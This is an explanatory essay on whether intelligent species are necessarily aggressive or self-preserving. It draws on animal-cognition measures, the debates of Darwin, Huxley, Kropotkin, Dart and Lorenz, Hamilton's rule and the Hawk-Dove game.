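# Are intelligent species necessarily aggressive or self-preserving? The evidence from animal cognition and evolutionary theory

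## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Many people assume that an intelligent species must be aggressive, or must at least put its own survival first. The reasoning behind the assumption runs roughly as follows. Evolution is a competition; those who fight and look after themselves win competitions; so a species clever enough to build a civilisation must have come from a long line of fighters. Versions of it turn up in writing about human warfare, in predictions about machines, and in the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that advanced aliens might come to conquer. Biologists and psychologists have gathered a good deal of evidence that bears on the matter, from apes, octopuses and foxes among others, but that evidence is hard to use while the assumption stays in one piece. It contains at least three claims:

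- Claim A: every intelligent species is aggressive.
- Claim B: more intelligence goes with more aggression.
- Claim C: natural selection makes any intelligent species put its own survival first.

Claim A is universal, so refuting it takes only one species that plainly learns and solves problems and whose members do not threaten or harm one another. How hard such a species is to find depends on how much aggression counts. If an occasional threat over food is enough, claim A is probably close to true, but the same is then true of less intelligent species, so the aggression has nothing to do with intelligence. If the claim means frequent or deadly violence, exceptions should be easier to find. Even if every intelligent species on Earth were aggressive, that would not show that intelligent species are necessarily aggressive, because intelligence has evolved a limited number of times and we have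 evidence from only one planet.

Claim B describes a trend, so a single intelligent, gentle species would not refute it, just as one tall, thin person does not refute the link between height and weight. A comparison across many species, with sound measures of both traits, would refute it if aggression stayed level or fell as intelligence rose. Even if claim A is true, claim B could be false, because every intelligent species might be equally aggressive.

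Claim C is the most ambiguous, because "its own survival" can refer to the survival of an individual, its genes, its group or its species. If it means individual survival, the claim is false of a worker honeybee that dies after stinging a mammal. It is also false of animals that regularly give up their lives for something else, such as Pacific salmon, which breed once and then die (semelparity). The bee does fit the claim if it refers to genetic survival, because the relatives she defends carry copies of her genes, an effect counted in inclusive fitness. Her colony also benefits, but her species would survive with or without it. The interests of genes and species can even conflict. For example, a male lion that kills another male's cubs may leave more descendants of his own while reducing the number of lions. Evidence that animals act to preserve their genes is therefore not evidence that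 they will try to preserve their own lives, but arguments for claim C often treat the two as the same.

### Natural selection and fitness

Natural selection requires that individuals vary in some trait, that offspring tend to inherit the variation, and that the variation affects how much individuals reproduce in their environment. When all three conditions hold, the variants that leave more offspring become more common from one generation to the next.

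*How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* (Cauchoix and Chaine, 2016) argued that intelligence can evolve in this way like any other trait, though the evidence for the three conditions is uneven. For variation, the paper cited a meta-analysis in which members of the same species scored from 25 to 100 per cent on a task. For inheritance, it cited selective breeding experiments. Fruit flies bred for learning differed markedly from poor learners over 15 generations, and guppies bred for large or small brains differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size after two generations. The link to reproduction is the hardest to establish, because researchers have to test many wild animals and then find out how many young each one leaves.

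Fitness is an organism's genetic contribution to later generations. Survival adds to it only insofar as it helps the animal or its relatives reproduce. A bird that lives ten years and raises two young to breeding age has lower fitness than one that lives three years and raises six, and if the difference between them is heritable, selection favours the traits of the shorter-lived bird. Cauchoix and Chaine made the same distinction for humans, noting that general intelligence correlates with health and survival but not necessarily with the number of children who go on to reproduce.

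### Aggression, predation and dominance

Aggression here means behaviour that threatens or harms a member of the same species. This excludes hunting, which differs from aggression in the body and brain as well as in its target. *Aggression*, Kendrick's Gresham College lecture on the biology of war and peace, describes the difference in cats. A cat defending itself growls, hisses and arches its back while its heart rate and blood pressure rise. A cat stalking a mouse shows almost none of this. The medial part of the hypothalamus, a structure at the base of the brain, controls defence, and the lateral part controls the attack on prey. A skilled predator may therefore be mild towards its own kind, and a grazing animal may fight its rivals savagely, so a species' diet doesn't settle claim A or claim B.

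Researchers divide aggression proper into reactive aggression, an angry response to a threat or frustration, and proactive aggression, a planned attack made for gain. Kendrick argued that planned human violence is close to predation because it involves little emotional arousal. Intelligence could easily increase one kind of aggression and reduce the other. A cleverer species has more of the foresight needed for an ambush, but foresight also lets an animal see when a fight would do it more harm than good. Anyone who asserts claim B has to say which kind of aggression is supposed to rise, and whether the measure is threats, fights or deaths.

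Dominance is a relation in which one animal regularly gives way to another, usually over food, mates or space. According to Kendrick, a stable hierarchy depends largely on how animals expect one another to respond to a challenge, so an individual can hold a high rank with little overt aggression. Physical violence is relatively rare in most species, and threat displays and gestures of submission are far more common, because a serious fight between well-matched opponents tends to injure the winner too. Dominance differs from a wish to conquer, which is a motive to seize what outsiders have or to rule them. A hen that reaches the grain first outranks the other hens in her flock, but her rank is not evidence that she wants to take food from other flocks. Hierarchies in intelligent animals are therefore poor evidence that intelligent species are naturally inclined to conquer.

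### Measuring animal intelligence

Intelligence is the capacity to learn, solve new problems and adjust behaviour to reach goals. This is close to a definition that the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed for both machines and animals: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Logan, Avin and colleagues used this definition in *Beyond Brain Size* to show how hard intelligence is to measure. An observer has to know what the animal is trying to do, which is rarely obvious, and watch it in many settings. For example, nobody has reported wild rooks making or using tools, but rooks in a laboratory were very good at both.

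The most direct method is to give animals a new problem. Between 2007 and 2009, Sarah Benson-Amram and colleagues took steel-mesh boxes to nine North American zoos and offered them to 140 carnivores of 39 species, from small cats to bears. Each box held a favourite food, which the animal could see and smell, behind a door with a sliding bolt. Forty-nine animals from 23 species opened the box. Nine of the 13 bears succeeded, as did seven of the 13 members of the raccoon family, but only six of the 25 members of the dog family and none of the five mongooses. Successful animals became faster with repetition, which suggests that they were learning how the box worked rather than just forcing it open.

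The results, published in 2016, are among the best experimental support for using brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. After the researchers accounted for shared ancestry, species with large brains for their body size opened the box more often. Absolute brain size was not a significant predictor, and species that live in groups did no better than solitary ones. The support is limited, however, because the study used one task and tested between one and nine animals per species. The effect of relative brain size also narrowly missed statistical significance when the researchers looked only at each animal's first three trials. The dog family did rather badly, even though its average relative brain size almost equals that of bears.

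Temperament may also affect success at a puzzle. *In what sense are dogs special?*, a review of canine cognition, mentions a study whose investigators suspected that meerkats had solved problems through persistence more than cognitive ability. *Wild raccoons demonstrate flexibility and individuality in innovative problem-solving* reports that eight of the 35 wild raccoons that encountered a puzzle box learnt to open it, and that the best predictor of success was the variety of things a raccoon tried on its first visit. In the zoo experiment, variety of behaviour did not predict success, so the same kind of box may test somewhat different qualities in different places.

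Researchers can also count innovations reported in the wild, which requires no laboratory tests. In 1997 Louis Lefebvre and colleagues searched published reports for birds eating new foods or feeding in new ways, and found that the orders of birds with more such reports had larger forebrains for their body size. *Behavioral flexibility*, a later review, lists this result alongside similar ones in primates and carnivores. Logan and colleagues objected that behavior new to a birdwatcher may be routine for the bird, and argued that many "innovations" of New Caledonian crows are things the crows do all the time. Later evidence supports part of the method. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* tested captive passerines, the large order that includes crows, tits and finches, and found that species with more reported new techniques in the wild solved more problems.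 Reports of new foods did not predict their success. Counts of new techniques therefore have some claim to measure problem-solving, much more than counts of new foods do.

Researchers also test inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse in order to reach a better goal. In the most common test, the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from the open end of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal must still go round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food it can see. Loyant, Collins and Joly (2025), in *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, reviewed 143 papers and concluded that such tests often lack validity and reliability, meaning that they may not measure what they are meant to or produce consistent results. Some small-brained animals have matched large-brained ones. In a large comparison of mammals and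 birds, absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success, but the Asian elephant failed badly despite having the largest brain in the comparison. Nautilus' *The Paradox of the Elephant Brain* suggests, as one explanation, that the elephant did not care about the food.

Brain size is the easiest measure to collect, and for that reason the most widely used. Large animals tend to have large brains, so researchers usually correct for body size. The standard correction, the encephalization quotient, divides an animal's actual brain mass by the mass expected for its body:

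expected brain mass = *k* × (body mass)^*a*

The constants *k* and *a* come from a line fitted through many species. Humans score about seven when compared with other mammals and about three when compared with other primates (Magielse, Heuer and colleagues, 2022, *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*).

The quotient can mislead, as it does for capuchins and gorillas. Capuchins are small monkeys with large brains for their size, while gorillas have much larger brains but also far larger bodies. The quotient therefore ranks capuchins higher, but Magielse and colleagues point out that gorillas do better on tests of cognition. The psychologist Robert Deaner pooled results from nine kinds of task across 24 primate genera. In the resulting ranking, as given in Discover's *What Are the Smartest Primates?*, humans came first, gorillas fifth and capuchins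 eleventh. Deaner concluded that absolute brain size was the better guide, the reverse of what the zoo boxes showed for carnivores.

Much of the problem comes from the exponent *a*. With a traditional value of two-thirds, doubling an animal's body mass raises its expected brain mass by 59 per cent, so a very heavy animal needs an enormous brain to score well. *A farewell to EQ* proposes a value of about 0.27 for primates, derived from differences between males and females of the same species. At that value, doubling body mass raises expected brain mass by only 21 per cent. A quotient using this lower exponent fits the primate test results better than the old one does. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* (Willemet, 2013) goes further, arguing that no single exponent holds across mammals. A single line fitted to monkeys, apes and insect-eaters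 such as shrews puts the largest-brained apes below expectation and the smallest-brained insect-eaters above it.

Dropping the correction for body size does not work either, since elephants and whales have bigger brains than humans, which Deaner himself called a puzzle in a report from Grand Valley State University. The relationship between brain volume and number of neurons also varies between groups of animals. As neurons are added, rodent brains increase in volume much more than primate brains do, so primate brains fit more neurons into the same space.

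Some researchers think the idea of a single scale is mistaken. Barton and Barrett argued in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* that cognition depends on each animal's senses and movements, and that rankings of general intelligence measure closeness to humans. *The lemur baseline* gives them some support. On one battery of tests, apes and baboons beat lemurs at spatial problems, but lemurs did about as well on the social ones, despite a more than 200-fold difference in brain size between the smallest lemur and the largest apes. Deaner's ranking is evidence for a single scale, since few genera in it did well on one kind of task and notably badly on another. On this evidence, a rough general scale seems defensible within primates, but not across animals as different as octopuses, crows and whales.

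### What the limits mean for claim B

Testing whether more intelligent species are more aggressive requires ranking species by intelligence, and the result can depend on the measure used. Capuchins have larger brains than gorillas relative to body size, but gorillas score higher on cognitive tests. If gorillas turned out to be less aggressive than capuchins, the pair would support claim B with relative brain size as the measure, but count against it with test scores.

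Noisy measures also make a real correlation look weaker than it is. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences, and the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If half the variation in both the intelligence and the aggression scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.6 would show up as 0.3, and a small sample of species could miss it. Failing to find a link is therefore weak evidence against claim B unless the measures are reliable and the sample is large.

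The tests can also create a misleading link between intelligence and aggression. A bold, persistent animal may do well with a puzzle box and also pick more fights, so the two traits would appear to rise together even if temperament explained both. In the zoo experiment, animals that approached the box sooner were no more successful, which eases the concern about boldness, but those that worked at it longer tended to do better. Tests of inhibitory control may bias the result in the opposite direction. Loyant and colleagues illustrate this control with low-ranking animals that must refrain from feeding or mating in front of dominant ones, and an animal that is good at such restraint may also refrain from attacking.

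Comparing close relatives avoids some of these problems, because the animals share much of their anatomy and can take the same tests in the same way. But two species provide only one comparison, however many individuals a researcher watches.

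## From Darwin to Lorenz: struggle, mutual aid and the aggressive instinct

Charles Darwin used the phrase "struggle for existence" to mean much more than fighting, though the idea that evolution favours fighters owes a good deal to it. In *The Origin of Species* (1859), he explained that he used the phrase in "a large and metaphorical sense", which included the dependence of one living thing on another and success in leaving offspring, which he thought more important than the life of the individual. Two hungry dogs struggle over food in the ordinary sense, and might bite each other. In Darwin's wider sense, a plant at the edge of a desert struggles against drought, and mistletoe struggles with other fruiting plants to attract the birds that spread its seeds.

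Drawing on the economist Thomas Malthus, Darwin argued that organisms struggle for existence because every species produces more young than can survive. Most of the deaths he described had nothing to do with aggression. He marked 357 weed seedlings as they came up on a cleared plot three feet by two, and 295 died, mostly eaten by slugs and insects. He estimated that the winter of 1854–55 killed four-fifths of the birds on his land.

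Darwin also wrote that the struggle is nearly always most severe between members of the same species, which out of context sounds like claim A. His reason was that they live in the same places, need the same food and face the same dangers. In one of his examples, a farmer sows several varieties of wheat together and keeps resowing the mixed seed. Within a few years, the variety that is most fertile or best suited to the soil displaces the others. Competition within a species can therefore be intense without aggression.

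Twelve years later, Darwin proposed in *The Descent of Man* that any animal with strong social instincts would inevitably acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to the human level. He reasoned that an urge such as hunger is strong but brief, and hard to recall once the animal has eaten, whereas the social instinct is always present. An animal clever enough to remember its past actions would feel dissatisfied when it recalled following a passing urge instead of its social instinct. Language would then let the community express its wishes, and habit would strengthen obedience to them.

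This is almost the opposite of claim B, but Darwin did not expect every conscience to forbid violence. If people grew up in the same conditions as hive bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, as worker bees kill the drones. He also thought animals feel sympathy only for members of their own community, so a species with a conscience could still be violent towards outsiders.

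Darwin's evidence was mostly anecdotal and often second-hand. The German naturalist Alfred Brehm told of a large male baboon that came back down a mountain to fetch a young one from a pack of dogs. A Captain Stansbury found an old, blind pelican on a salt lake in Utah. It was so fat that Darwin concluded its companions must have been feeding it. But he also reported that some herd animals drive out a wounded companion or gore it to death.

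### Huxley's gladiators and Kropotkin's Siberia

The biologist Thomas Henry Huxley, Darwin's best-known defender, took a harsher view. Huxley (1888), in *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society*, compared the animal world to a gladiators' show in which "the strongest, the swiftest, and the cunningest live to fight another day". He believed that early humans had lived in the same way, each at war with everyone outside the family, and that the toughest and shrewdest survived. If that is right, selection favoured shrewdness partly because it helped people to win fights, which is one way to argue for claim B.

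Huxley did not admire this struggle. He considered nature neither moral nor immoral, and thought that society began when people set limits to the struggle. He had little evidence that animals of the same species are constantly at war. His main example was a wolf hunting a deer, which is predation. For early humans, he relied on prehistoric remains that he admitted were imperfect.

Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, thought that Huxley had misrepresented both nature and Darwin. As a young man who had recently read the *Origin*, he explored eastern Siberia and northern Manchuria and looked eagerly for bitter competition within species, but hardly ever found it. He saw snowstorms, late frosts and floods kill huge numbers of animals, and he saw the survivors band together. On the river Amur, thousands of fallow deer gathered from an area almost as big as Great Britain to cross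 at the narrowest point before deep snow arrived. In 1883 he came across a lecture by the zoologist Karl Kessler, who argued that mutual aid matters more than mutual struggle in the evolution of species. When Huxley's essay appeared, Kropotkin replied with a series of articles, which became a book.

In *Mutual Aid*, Kropotkin (1902) drew on a far wider range of animals than Huxley had. He described ants that regurgitate food for hungry nestmates, pelicans that form a half-circle to drive fish towards the shore, and wagtails that together chase off a sparrowhawk. At the Brighton Aquarium in 1882, he watched horseshoe crabs push for over an hour at one that had fallen on its back. He took this for a rescue, though the crabs may have been doing something simpler. The crested screamer, a South American bird, is one of his best cases against claim A. It has formidable weapons but, according to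 the naturalist he quoted, very rarely quarrels.

Kropotkin also argued that the most sociable animals in each class are the most intelligent, and gave ants, parrots and monkeys as examples. He reasoned that a solitary animal has no language, nobody to imitate and no shared experience to draw on. Orangutans and gorillas did not fit this view, since he believed that neither was sociable, and he suggested that both were the last remnants of once much more numerous species. He was wrong about gorillas, which live in groups, but orangutans are an exception to his rule.

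Even if sociable animals are more intelligent, they need not be more peaceful. Kropotkin himself reported that the sparrows of the Luxembourg Gardens in Paris supported one another but fought bitterly with any other sparrows that tried to come in. Cooperation can also make attacks more effective, as when chimpanzees join in groups to kill their neighbours.

Both writers chose examples that suited them. Kropotkin acknowledged that his book emphasised the sociable side of animals because so many others had described the opposite, and that it was hard to estimate how common each kind of behaviour was. Much of his own experience also came from a region where the weather kept animal numbers low, so he was looking for competition where there was probably least of it. He also exaggerated some of his stories. His account of the blind pelican, for example, gives the impression that Stansbury saw the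 other birds feeding it. Still, his examples do establish that constant fighting is not the normal condition of animal life.

### Dart's killer apes

In the mid-twentieth century, the debate turned to fossils. Raymond Dart, an anatomist in South Africa, had in 1925 named *Australopithecus africanus*, an upright-walking relative of humans with a roughly ape-sized brain. Dart (1953) argued in *The Predatory Transition from Ape to Man* that our ancestors had differed from living apes in being "confirmed killers". He traced human cruelty, from ancient massacres to the atrocities of the Second World War, to this predatory past.

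Dart's evidence came from animal bones found with the australopithecines at three sites, Taung, Sterkfontein and Makapansgat. Many baboon skulls had double-furrowed fractures, which seemed to match the two ridges at the lower end of an antelope's upper arm bone. Those ridges were often damaged, so he concluded that the australopithecines had used the bones as clubs. He interpreted horns and splintered bones as daggers, and jaws with chipped teeth as saws and scrapers. Some australopithecine skulls had the same fractures, so he believed australopithecines had also killed and eaten one another. Robert Ardrey popularised the idea in books such as *African Genesis*, and, according to TalkOrigins Archive's *Biographies*, it inspired the opening scene of the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

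Later work explained the bones without killer apes. The South African palaeontologist C. K. Brain studied goat bones in Namibian villages, where people had eaten the meat and dogs had gnawed the leftovers. The dense lower end of the upper arm bone survived far more often than the softer upper end. The bones at Makapansgat showed the same pattern, which Dart had attributed to australopithecines collecting clubs. At Swartkrans, another South African cave, Brain found that two holes in a young australopithecine's skull matched the spacing of a leopard's lower canines, so the supposed hunters had been prey. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The killer ape is dead* says that most experts came to picture a small band searching the savannah for seeds, roots and perhaps a hare or some ostrich eggs, and occasionally hunting larger game. Dart was partly right about diet, because later human ancestors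 such as *Homo erectus* did eat a lot of meat.

Proof that australopithecines hunted would not have shown that they were aggressive towards one another. Dart's theory did not support claim B either. He thought it absurd to suppose that such violence required a large brain, and he placed it at a stage when our ancestors' brains were no bigger than an ape's.

### Lorenz and the instinct that builds up

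The Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz also thought that aggression was innate, but he regarded it as useful. In *On Aggression*, published in German in 1963 and in English in 1966, he argued that fights between members of a species spread them over the available territory, so that they do not exhaust the food in one place. Kirkus Reviews likened the effect to a small town having only as many doctors as it needs.

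Lorenz's more disputed idea, the "hydraulic model", concerned what makes an animal fight. Kendrick compares it to a pressure cooker. Pressure builds up while the animal is not fighting, until a suitable stimulus, usually a rival, opens the valve and the pressure escapes as an attack. The higher the pressure, the weaker the stimulus needed. If the model is right, animals will look for fights, be calmer afterwards, and be aggressive even if reared alone. Any species with such an instinct would have to fight from time to time, however intelligent it was.

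According to a review of *On Aggression*, Lorenz described two pairs of cichlids, a family of often aggressive fish, living on either side of a transparent partition. Each fish threatened the neighbour of its own sex and left its mate alone. When weed grew over the partition, a male would begin to mistreat his mate. Once somebody had cleaned it, he went back to harmless clashes with the neighbour. Lorenz thought the male's aggression had built up because it had no outlet. But the neighbour may simply have provoked him more than the female did, drawing his attacks away from her while it was in view. Telling these explanations apart would require testing whether the male grew steadily more aggressive the longer he went without a fight.

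Other evidence is harder to fit into the model. In many species, an animal that has just won a fight is more likely to fight again and to win, whereas the model predicts that it should be calmer. Hunger builds up because the body uses energy that it has to replace, but nobody has found anything that an animal similarly runs short of when it does not fight. The psychologist J. A. Deutsch amended the model so that an animal stops when its aggression has achieved its aim, for example when the rival leaves. In this version, fighting depends more on what happens around the animal and less on a store of energy that has to run out.

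Kendrick nevertheless thinks that observations of many species largely support Lorenz's predictions. Some do, but not all of them test whether aggressive pressure builds up. If an animal reared alone attacks the first stranger it meets, it did not have to learn aggression from others, but the same could be true of an animal that fights only when a rival provokes it.

Critics also found the theory vague and less original than it looked. *Violence of man*, a review article, notes that Lorenz never defined aggression precisely. Schneirla (1968), in *Instinct and Aggression*, pointed out that Herbert Spencer and Sigmund Freud had already proposed an aggressive instinct. Much of the criticism concerned how Lorenz applied his theory to people. He argued that our ancestors had never evolved strong inhibitions against killing because they lacked dangerous teeth or claws, and that intelligence then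 gave them weapons faster than new inhibitions could evolve. On this view, intelligence makes aggression deadlier but not more frequent, so whether the argument supports claim B depends on whether one measures aggression by the number of fights or the number of deaths.

### The Seville Statement

In 1986 an international group of scientists met in Seville to reject the idea that biology condemns humans to war, and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific organisation, later adopted their statement. In Kendrick's summary, the signatories called it scientifically incorrect to say any of the following:

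- Humans have inherited a tendency to make war from their animal ancestors.
- Genes programme war or any other violent behaviour.
- Human evolution has selected for aggression more than for other kinds of behaviour.
- Humans have a "violent brain".
- Instinct, or any other single motive, causes war.

Kendrick associates the statement with a popular "wish" view that aggression comes from experience and outside circumstances, and replies that aggression almost certainly comes from both nature and nurture. That is a little unfair, because someone can deny that genes programme violence and still accept that they influence it. The anthropologist Robin Fox objected instead that the signatories had condemned opinions hardly anyone held. The claim about animal ancestors was also less certain than its wording suggested, because researchers in Tanzania had already reported chimpanzees killing members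 of a neighbouring group.

The statement is a reasonable answer to anyone who thinks war is inevitable. It has much less bearing on claim A, because a species with no instinct for war could still have members that regularly fight over food or mates.

### Why armed animals hold back

Lorenz's account of how animals avoid killing one another has lasted better than his pressure model. Many fights follow a ritual in which opponents display, threaten and test each other's strength until one gives way. Lorenz's colleague Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt gathered examples in *The Fighting Behavior of Animals* (1961) and reported that all-out fights usually occur in species without deadly weapons. Animals with a dangerous bite sometimes injure each other, but the winner stops attacking when the loser runs away or adopts a submissive posture. Lorenz had described such surrenders in wolves and dogs.

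He explained this restraint as being for the good of the species, which would suffer if its members kept killing one another. Darwin had similarly argued that communities with the most sympathetic members would rear the most offspring, and Kropotkin that competition always harms the species. But a benefit to the species doesn't explain why selection would preserve restraint in each animal. A wolf that killed his beaten rivals might leave more descendants even if the population shrank, as might a lion that kills another male's cubs.

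Restraint must therefore benefit the animal that shows it, or its relatives. Lorenz did not say what the benefit was, so it remained unclear why a wolf so often spares a rival it could kill. Biologists found an answer in the 1970s using game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others do.

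## What natural selection favours: the theory from 1964 to 1981

In the early 1960s, many biologists still explained restraint by its benefit to the species, an idea they had to abandon before game theory could help. The British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued in 1962 that animals hold back from fighting, and even from breeding, so that their group doesn't exhaust its food. He thought that groups without such restraint would starve and restrained groups would replace them.

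The American biologist George Williams attacked this reasoning in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He accepted that behaviour often benefits a group, but denied that the benefit explains why the behaviour evolved. A herd of fast deer, for example, may survive wolves that would wipe out a slower herd. But selection among individual deer is enough to explain their speed, because wolves catch the slow ones in every generation. Williams proposed that biologists attribute an adaptation to selection between groups only when selection between individuals cannot account for it.

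Selection between groups is usually weaker than selection between individuals. According to The Conversation's *Origins of altruism*, when the good of the group conflicts with that of the individual, the individual's interests almost always prevail. Suppose that every pair in a flock of birds lays three eggs, although it could feed five young, and that this spares the food supply. A pair that lays five will leave more descendants than its neighbours, so the tendency to lay five will spread through the flock. The flock may eventually starve, but by then few of the birds that lay three will be left. Restrained groups could prevail only if groups died out very often and exchanged very few members. These conditions are unusual, though some later models of human warfare rely on them.

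This refutes one version of claim C. A species may last for millions of years because its members are good at breeding, even if none of them acts to preserve it, so there is no general reason to expect the members of an intelligent species to do so.

### Hamilton's rule

Animals do sometimes sacrifice themselves, however, and W. D. Hamilton had already explained how selection could favour this. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I* (Hamilton, 1964) began with the familiar case of parental care. A gene that makes a mother spend food and effort on her young can spread because each of them has a 50% chance of carrying a copy. A full sibling is just as likely to carry a copy as a son or daughter, so a gene for helping siblings can spread in the same way.

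Biologists call the resulting condition Hamilton's rule:

*rb* > *c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, and *b* is the number of extra offspring its relatives gain. Relatedness, *r*, is the chance that any given gene in the helper is also in a relative because both inherited it from the same ancestor. In most animals *r* is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Bradshaw and McMahon (2008) use the rule to explain why some animals give up a chance to breed and instead help close relatives raise young.

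Suppose an animal dies saving three full siblings from a predator, and each of the four would raise two young if it lived. The rescuer loses two offspring, so *c* = 2. Its siblings gain six between them, so *b* = 6 and *rb* = 1/2 × 6 = 3. Because 3 is greater than 2, a gene that inclines animals to such rescues will spread. With only two siblings to save, *rb* would be exactly 2 and the gene would gain nothing. Hamilton made the same calculation when he wrote that nobody in his model would die for a single person, but that everyone would die to save "more than two brothers, or four half-brothers, or eight first cousins".

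The result depends on several assumptions. The three siblings must be certain to die without help. If each had an even chance of escaping anyway, the rescue would add only three offspring on average, and *rb* would drop to 1.5. The siblings must share both parents with the rescuer, because with three half-siblings *rb* is again 1.5. They must also have as much breeding ahead of them as the rescuer. The survivors must not compete with one another for food or nest sites, or some of the six young will replace other young that carry the same genes. Hamilton also assumed, in his mathematics, that animals breed once, at a fixed time, that they mate at random and that selection is slow, but he thought it "would not be too foolhardy" to apply the principle more widely.

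In this model, selection tends to increase inclusive fitness. An animal's inclusive fitness is the number of offspring it would have had without help or harm from others, plus its effects on its relatives' offspring, each multiplied by *r*. An animal's prosperous nephews therefore add to its inclusive fitness only if it helped them to prosper.

The rule covers harm as well as help. An animal gains by robbing a full sibling if it can use more than half of what the sibling loses, and by robbing a half-sibling if it can use more than a quarter. With strangers, any gain is enough. Relatedness therefore limits aggression, but eliminates it only between clones. Hamilton expected animals to be most generous in species whose members stay close to where they were born, because their neighbours are then likely to be relatives. But relatives who stay put also compete with one another, which can cancel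 the advantage. Frank (2013) describes how research on dispersal and sex ratios later improved the theory.

Hamilton also considered animals that have finished breeding and so have no future offspring to lose by dying. *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II*, published the same year, discusses A. D. Blest's research on saturniid moths. Some of these moths are camouflaged. A bird that finds one learns to spot others, so a camouflaged moth that has bred endangers its neighbours by staying alive. Other species taste bad and have warning colours, and a bird that catches an old one may learn to leave the rest alone. Blest found that the camouflaged moths died soon after breeding, using up their remaining energy in random flight, while the distasteful ones lived on. Hamilton thought the selection involved was generally weak, but the pattern is not what one would expect if selection always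 favoured a longer life.

### Bees and ants that die for their colonies

A worker honeybee's sting has barbs that catch in a mammal's skin. When the bee pulls away, the sting tears out of her body with the venom sac attached and keeps pumping venom. She soon dies. Workers of *Colobopsis explodens*, an ant that lives in the treetops of Southeast Asia, defend their colony by gripping an intruding insect and contracting their abdomens until the body wall bursts, which covers the intruder in a sticky, toxic fluid.

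Hamilton proposed a genetic explanation for the devotion of such workers. Male bees, wasps and ants hatch from unfertilised eggs and have only one set of chromosomes, so all of a male's sperm are genetically identical. If a queen mates with one male, any two of her daughters share all the genes they inherit from their father and, on average, half of those they inherit from their mother. This makes *r* 3/4 between sisters but 1/2 between a female and her own daughter. Other things being equal, a female would pass on more copies of her genes by raising a sister than by raising a daughter.

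The explanation is weaker than it looks. A worker's relatedness to her brothers is only 1/4, so if she raises as many brothers as sisters the average is 1/2, which is no better than she would do with young of her own. Honeybee queens also mate with several males. If *n* males father equal numbers of daughters, the average relatedness between those daughters is

*r* = 1/4 + 1/(2*n*)

If a queen mates with eight males, an estimate Hamilton took from research of the time, *r* between her daughters is 5/16. He was surprised that workers did so much for such distantly related sisters, and suggested that colony life had become too successful to abandon. Later comparisons among bees, wasps and ants support him, because workers seem to have evolved in lineages whose queens still mated with one male. The unusual genetics of bees cannot be essential for workers to evolve, because termites also have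 workers and soldiers, and both sexes of termite have two sets of chromosomes.

The exact value of *r* may matter less to the evolution of the fatal sting than how little a honeybee worker loses by dying. She cannot mate and rarely lays the unfertilised eggs that would become drones, so she gives up almost no offspring. Her relatives lose her remaining weeks of work, which is little in a colony of tens of thousands, while a bear that reaches the comb can destroy the entire brood. Away from the nest, where she has no brood to defend, the same bee will usually protect herself by flying off when something disturbs her at a flower.

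### The Hawk-Dove game

Kinship cannot explain why unrelated rivals so often spare each other. John Maynard Smith, a British biologist, and George Price, an American who had taught himself population genetics, collected examples that puzzled them. In many snake species, males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not strike an opponent that turns away and exposes its side. The horns of the Arabian oryx point so far backwards that males have to kneel to fight.

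In *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (1973), Maynard Smith and Price asked whether such restraint could benefit the animals that showed it. They looked for an evolutionarily stable strategy, a way of behaving that no rare alternative can displace once it is common. They used a computer to simulate 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies. A winner received 60 points and a seriously injured animal lost 100, with smaller adjustments for scratches and wasted time. Each dangerous attack had a one-in-ten chance of causing a serious injury.

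One strategy, Hawk, attacked until it was injured or its opponent fled. In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points, while a rare Mouse, which fled from any attack, averaged 19.5, so constant all-out fighting was unstable. The most successful strategy was Retaliator, which displayed harmlessly unless attacked and then hit back. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator averaged 29 points and a rare Hawk averaged −18.1. A rare Mouse also averaged 29, since neither Mice nor Retaliators start fights, but no strategy did better. Other researchers later found a second stable outcome among the same strategies, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies, which attack but run away if the opponent fights back. Two species with the same weapons and the same prizes could therefore evolve different habits, depending on how their ancestors behaved.

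Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, analysed a simpler version with two strategies, which biologists call the Hawk-Dove game. A Hawk fights until it wins or is hurt. A Dove displays, but retreats if its opponent attacks. The prize is worth *V* and an injury costs *C*, both measured in expected offspring. With *V* = 4 and *C* = 10, the payoffs are:

| | Opponent is a Hawk | Opponent is a Dove |
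|---|---|---|
| Payoff to a Hawk | (*V* − *C*)/2 = −3 | *V* = 4 |
| Payoff to a Dove | 0 | *V*/2 = 2 |

When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining 4 or losing 10, an average of −3. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gains 4 and the Dove leaves unhurt with nothing. When two Doves meet, each wins half the time, an average of 2.

Neither strategy can take over completely. A rare Hawk among Doves earns 4 while they earn 2, so Hawks increase. A rare Dove among Hawks earns 0 while they earn −3, so Doves increase. The mixture settles where both do equally well. If a proportion *p* of the population are Hawks, that happens when

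−3*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 2(1 − *p*)

The solution is *p* = 0.4, which equals *V*/*C*. At that value a Hawk averages −3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.6 = 1.2, and a Dove averages 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The population may consist of 40 per cent Hawks and 60 per cent Doves, or every animal may play Hawk in 40 per cent of its contests.

Everyone would do better in a population made up only of Doves, where the average payoff is 2. Somebody wins the prize in every contest, so the lost 0.8 is entirely due to injuries. But this population cannot last, because any animal that turns Hawk doubles its own payoff. Selection therefore produces neither the most peaceful population nor the most aggressive one, and it does not maximise the average number of offspring.

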